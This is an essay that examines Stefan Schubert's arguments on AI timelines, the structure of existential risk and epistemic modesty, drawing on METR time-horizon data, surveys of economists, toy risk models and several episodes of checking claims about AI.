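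Schubert gives two reasons for putting less weight on these answers than on benchmarks and revenue. The respondents may not have fully absorbed how extreme the scenario was when they estimated its effects. He also suspects that they haven't thought much about how AI affects growth, so they may not be experts on it the way climate scientists are experts on warming. Kevin Kuruc disputed the second reason in the comments, saying that the institute appeared to have chosen economists who work on the economics of AI.

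Kuruc and Jacob Peacock also thought the forecasts were less modest than they looked. Kuruc guessed that without AI, growth in 2050 might be about 1.75%, so 3.5% would be twice as fast. Peacock pointed out that American labour force participation has stayed between 58% and 67% since records began in the 1940s, even as women entered paid work in large numbers, and that the pandemic lowered it by only about three points. The forecast fall of six points, to below anything on record, is hard to call "only slightly" down, as Schubert had done. This correction helps his case, because it means the economists expected AI to matter more than he had recognised.

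Bouchard also distrusted surveys because small differences in wording can change the answers enormously, in one case by a factor of 750,000. The gap between 2047 and 2116 in the older survey supports this criticism.

The most important point about the institute's survey, made by David Mathers, is that its results are compatible with short timelines. The economists were told to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2030 and asked what would then happen to the economy, so their answers hardly bear on when it will arrive. Schubert therefore had less need to discount those answers than he thought. They don't conflict with his claim that AI will become a large part of the economy unless he also expects it to transform growth and employment.

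### Who has the burden of proof?

Schubert concludes that long timelines remain possible, since new technical obstacles or political intervention could delay progress. But he argues that expecting the trends to break is no longer the conservative position, and that the burden of proof is now on those who believe in very long timelines. He doesn't define "very long", but his opening question is about human-level AI "within the next few decades".

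Much of the discussion was about a bolder claim than Schubert's. Bouchard took the title to mean that the evidence now favours human-level AI in the near future, and complained that two of the four kinds of evidence don't support this. The complaint about the title is fair, but someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 can accept everything Bouchard says about the next few years and still agree with Schubert. A bet against short timelines, like the one Vasco Grilo offered in the comments for up to $10,000, wouldn't settle whether Schubert is right either.

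Bouchard's demand for a causal explanation affects the conclusion, because a trend that nobody can explain is weak evidence about what will happen decades ahead. But people who think that progress will stop short of human abilities need a causal explanation just as much. We know that the car can't exceed the speed of light, but nobody has identified a comparable limit for AI.

Researchers can also partly explain the trend. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes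 up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A sceptic who argues from this evidence is making the kind of case Schubert asks for.

Michael Goff made a different objection, that "human-level" is too vague for a forecast. Researchers once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the best humans at chess, but IBM's Deep Blue did it without general intelligence in 1997. Mathers suggested asking instead whether AI could replace human labour if no regulations prevented it. Progress on checkable tasks is not enough to meet that standard.

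### The evidence since May 2026

METR's trend has continued since Schubert wrote, and progress has been faster than some well-informed forecasters expected. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40. When she reviewed those predictions in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. The working week in METR's November results, about 40 hours, matches her 80th percentile. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not yet appeared.

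Results on less tidy work are weaker. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. But within a year, models improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work. Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

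Financial news has been favourable but less relevant. Anthropic's stock market flotation was very successful, but share prices reflect investors' hopes, and Schubert gives those less weight than what customers pay.

The most serious challenge comes from data on how employees of AI companies use their own models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with estimates based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, he put the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher. He also found that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the chart implied.

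If the gap stayed the same size, it would add only about 18 months at METR's rate, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Slower growth would cause a much longer delay. Getting from 16 minutes to 160 hours takes about nine doublings, which means less than three years at METR's rate but about nine years if the horizon doubles annually. Physical work may take longer still, as one commenter on Schubert's essay suggested. But AI would need forty years to reach a month-long horizon on the kind of work OpenAI measured only if the horizon doubled about once every four years.

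## What does he find wrong with common arguments about AI risk?

Schubert criticises both sceptics and people who worry about existential risk. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected to presenting the risk as disjunctive, that is, as several separate threats, any one of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

He compares two people's beliefs about the next 50 years. Alice sees a 20% risk from a single threat. Bob sees risks of 6%, 6%, 5% and 5% from four independent threats, so in his view humanity has to escape all four:

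chance of escaping all four = 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 80%

Bob's total risk is therefore also about 20%. Schubert thinks a single big risk like Alice's is unlikely, but much more credible than Bob's four smaller ones. He expects many people to find Bob more reasonable, because one big fear can look fanatical, while several smaller ones look balanced and humble. In his view, though, serious existential threats seem to arise rarely, and it's debatable whether humanity faces even one yet, so four at once would be very surprising. He also finds it plausible that the distribution of risks is heavy-tailed, meaning most threats are tiny and a few are far larger than the rest.

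Schubert says that people who write about existential risk often give similar attention to several unrelated threats, which suggests that the threats are roughly similar in size. He thinks that if the near-term risk is high, most of it probably comes from AI and possibly synthetic biology, so writers should emphasise those.

The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, gave a talk on how the risks had changed since his book *The Precipice* (2020), discussing climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI in turn. In the book, he estimated the risk over the next century at about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These estimates fit Schubert's picture, but someone who hears only the list could easily miss that Ord considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war.

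### A toy model

Some invented numbers show how strong the argument is. Suppose there are ten independent candidate threats. Each has a 5% chance of being a risk of at least 5%, and a 1.25% chance of being a risk of at least 20%. Risks four times as large are thus four times as rare, which is a simple example of a heavy tail. The chance that at least one of the ten is a large risk like Alice's is:

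1 − (1 − 0.0125)^10 ≈ 12%

The chance that four or more are risks of at least 5%, as Bob believes, is about 0.1%. Before anyone looks at evidence about particular threats, Alice's kind of world is more than a hundred times as likely as Bob's. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | At least one risk of 20% or more | Four or more risks of 5% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 12% | 0.1% |
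| Large risks four times as rare | 3% | 0.1% |
| All serious risks six times as common | 54% | 35% |
| Shared cause | 10% | 4% |

The conclusion still holds if the tail is thinner, but it depends heavily on serious risks being rare. Someone who thinks modern technology often creates serious risks has little reason to prefer Alice.

The last row assumes a 5% chance that the world is in a fragile state, perhaps because international cooperation has broken down. In that state, half of the candidates are risks of at least 5%. The other numbers are set so that each candidate still has the same overall chance of being serious. This makes Bob's kind of world about forty times as likely as in the basic model, though still less likely than Alice's. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to effective altruists, criticises the movement's narrow focus on this subject and stresses how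 interconnected the world is. AI and synthetic biology, for example, are connected if AI helps people make pathogens. But a shared cause may also make Bob's disasters tend to happen together, which would put his total below 20%. It would be 6% if the smaller risks overlapped completely with the largest.

Bob's numbers may also reflect ignorance. Suppose he knows that one of four threats carries a 20% risk and the others are harmless, but has no idea which one it is. He should then put 5% on each. He agrees with Alice about what the world is like but can't identify the threat. Schubert's argument isn't an objection to Bob's estimates in this case, although Bob would find it hard to follow Schubert's advice to emphasise one or two threats.

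But ignorance alone doesn't justify a figure as high as 5%. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises people who answer doubts about strong claims by insisting that the claims have at least a "nontrivial probability". *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, by contrast, holds that precautions are justified even if there is only a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. The two positions can be reconciled, because a 1% risk of extinction would justify a lot of precaution, but somebody still has to show that the risk is that high. Schubert makes a similar point with his example of Bob, whose small percentages only look modest.

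Alice has a problem too, because estimates of existential risk are very uncertain and the threat at the top of a ranking is likely to be one whose risk somebody has overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In June 2026, the blogger titotal simulated it in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* and found that the top-ranked estimate was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000, though the factor could be far higher or lower under different assumptions. The curse gives Alice reason to lower her 20%, but it doesn't favour Bob, who may have picked his four threats from a longer list in the same way.

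Schubert's argument also leaves open how many ways AI itself could cause a catastrophe. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts models in which several conditions must all hold for a disaster with models in which any one of them is enough. Nate Soares uses the second kind of model for AI. This is consistent with Schubert's argument because the ways AI could go wrong have an obvious shared cause, whereas Bob's threats are supposed to be independent.

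### Other people's beliefs as evidence

Bob looks humble because he spreads his bets, but Schubert is more interested in whether people take others' views seriously. He defends epistemic modesty, which means giving substantial weight to what other informed people believe. In a forum comment, he explained that knowledgeable people's belief in a view is evidence for it. He considers this kind of reasoning valid and important, though particular uses of it can be mistaken.

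One text he recommends, Lewis's (2017) *In defence of epistemic modesty*, takes a much stronger position. Lewis argues that people should give their own impression no more weight than that of anyone equally reliable, and should adopt the view that an idealised expert consensus implies. Luise (2023), in *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]*, describes the procedure as finding out what each person would believe on their own reasoning, judging how reliable each person is, and taking a weighted average. If two equally good judges of trees put the chance that a tree is an oak at 30% and 60%, both should settle on 45%.

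A commenter asked why they should average the two numbers instead of combining the evidence behind them. The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of the trees in the area are oaks, and that the two judges have noticed entirely different features of this one. Both have then found evidence that it is an oak, since both put the chance above 10%. In odds, the calculation is:

combined odds = (1/9) × (0.43 ÷ 1/9) × (1.5 ÷ 1/9) ≈ 5.8

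This is a probability of about 85%, far above either judge's estimate. Averaging makes more sense if the judges looked at the same features and interpreted them differently. So even someone who accepts that others' beliefs are evidence has to know where those beliefs come from.

Schubert thinks people usually err by deferring too little. In October 2023, he published a piece on "underdeference", which begins by observing that disagreement often gives us reason to move towards the other person's view. On the forum, he quoted *Social information use and social information waste*, a review by Morin, Jacquet and colleagues of experiments on how well people use information from others. Forty-five studies found that participants used too little of it, and four found that they used too much.

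Schubert also quoted the review's caveat that copying others works well when most of them have investigated for themselves, but badly when most of them are also copying. The experiments may therefore provide little evidence about a close-knit community in which people read the same few authors.

Schubert has pointed to another problem with relying on what informed people say in public. Those who believe in an idea unusually strongly may be more likely to publish on it. Suppose that ten researchers put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 50%. Their average is about 13%, but if only the three most worried write about it, readers will see an average of about 32%. The bias can go the other way if confident sceptics do most of the writing. Expert surveys reduce this problem if they get answers from people who would never write an essay on the subject.

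### Counting the same opinion twice

The standard objection to modesty is that deference can make a community count the same opinion several times. The forum discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty* includes an example from Lewis's essay. Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and Charlie takes this as her independent opinion, the average becomes:

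(80% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 60%

Adam's opinion now counts one and a half times. In a large community, many people may hold a view mainly because others do, and each new believer will look like further evidence for it.

Lewis's remedy is for people to distinguish their credence "by my lights", based only on their own reasoning, from their credence "all things considered", which includes deference. They should usually publish the first and act on the second. Schubert has also referred to this distinction, noting that an argument on the forum seemed to assume that people don't use it. The distinction helps only if people can tell the two credences apart, which is hard when their own reasoning comes largely from a community's shared reading.

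Another commenter simulated a crowd that estimates a cow's weight one person at a time, with each guess a mixture of the person's own observation and the average so far:

guess = D × crowd average + (1 − D) × own observation

The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, but individuals' guesses were most accurate when everybody deferred by about 78%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they explain why a community might want its members to report their own impressions even when those are less accurate than their deferential guesses.

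This matters for AI risk because effective altruists defer to each other a lot. Luise complains that they rely on a few leading thinkers with unusual views, which is modest towards those thinkers but not towards outside experts. A commenter on her summary said that effective altruists tend to adopt their community's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, roughly 3–20%. The commenter found it unclear whether they should listen to their own specialists or to more established AI researchers. *Ingroup Deference* argues that, as a first approximation, members of the community have no more reason to defer to each other than to anyone else on questions without a consensus.

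This approximation may be too rough for AI, because some effective altruists have studied it far more than most outsiders. But a newcomer who finds that fifty effective altruists agree about AI should ask how many of them reached the view independently.

AI is also an awkward subject for people who recommend deferring to outside experts. Lewis criticized the record of the rationalists, a community focused on improving reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism, but he credited them with "one big win" on AI, which they would have missed by deferring to the mainstream. Lewis answers that contrarians are usually wrong and that nobody can reliably identify the exceptions in advance. Schubert's milder view fits the case more easily, since it allows an unusual argument to outweigh the consensus if it is good enough.

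### Checking claims

Schubert thinks that judging whether an argument is good enough often takes no advanced method. In *The most basic rationality techniques are often neglected*, Schubert (2021) recalls that most of the fallacies he found when he checked opinion pieces and election debates were "extremely basic and boring". Perhaps the most common was to give no evidence for a claim that needed it. He recommends stronger social norms in favour of simple habits, such as defining terms and not attacking positions that nobody holds. A commenter replied that people may know these rules and still break them when a subject makes them emotional.

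Schubert also criticised overconfident interpretations of the crisis at OpenAI while the facts were still unclear. In November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days. People quickly explained the dismissal as a revolt by effective altruists or a reaction to a dangerous breakthrough.

Schubert's caution was justified. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that an outside law firm had traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later accused him of withholding information from the board and misleading it. Safety worries may still have made some directors less willing to trust Altman, but these accounts give little support to the dramatic explanations of the first few days.

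In an article on the forum, the journalist Garrison Lovely cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reported that materials scientists who used AI discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In 2025, Schubert pointed out that MIT had reviewed the paper and concluded that it "should be withdrawn from public discourse". MIT said it had no confidence in the data, so the paper is no evidence either way about AI's effect on research. Lovely agreed to correct the article and said he had asked his editor at *Time* to add an update to a piece there.

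When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said the model outperformed professionals at "well-specified" knowledge work in 44 occupations. It based this on its GDPval test, in which experts compare AI's work with people's, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. Schubert drew attention to the words "well-specified", because much of the difficulty of a real job is working out what needs doing.

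OpenAI itself had acknowledged that GDPval left out work that requires several drafts or a lot of context. Newer models' poor results on Epoch AI's own tasks also support Schubert's point. But the GDPval results still matter, since companies can often specify a task more clearly if that lets them automate it.

Schubert made a similar point that month about chatbots and political persuasion. *Nature* and *Science* had just published large experiments in which talking with chatbots shifted people's political attitudes, often by several points on a 100-point scale. Schubert stressed the gap between effects in experiments and effects in the real world, which matters when using such results to predict how chatbots will affect elections.

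An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a conversation shifts a voter's attitude by eight points, that 5% of voters have such a conversation, and that a third of the effect lasts until election day:

average shift = 8 × 5% × 1/3 ≈ 0.13 points

The participants in the experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Most voters may never do so, and those who do also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns. Schubert was therefore right that the experiments don't establish a large effect on elections. The effect could still be large, though, because someone who talks to the same assistant every day for years may be influenced in ways that wouldn't show up in a single conversation.
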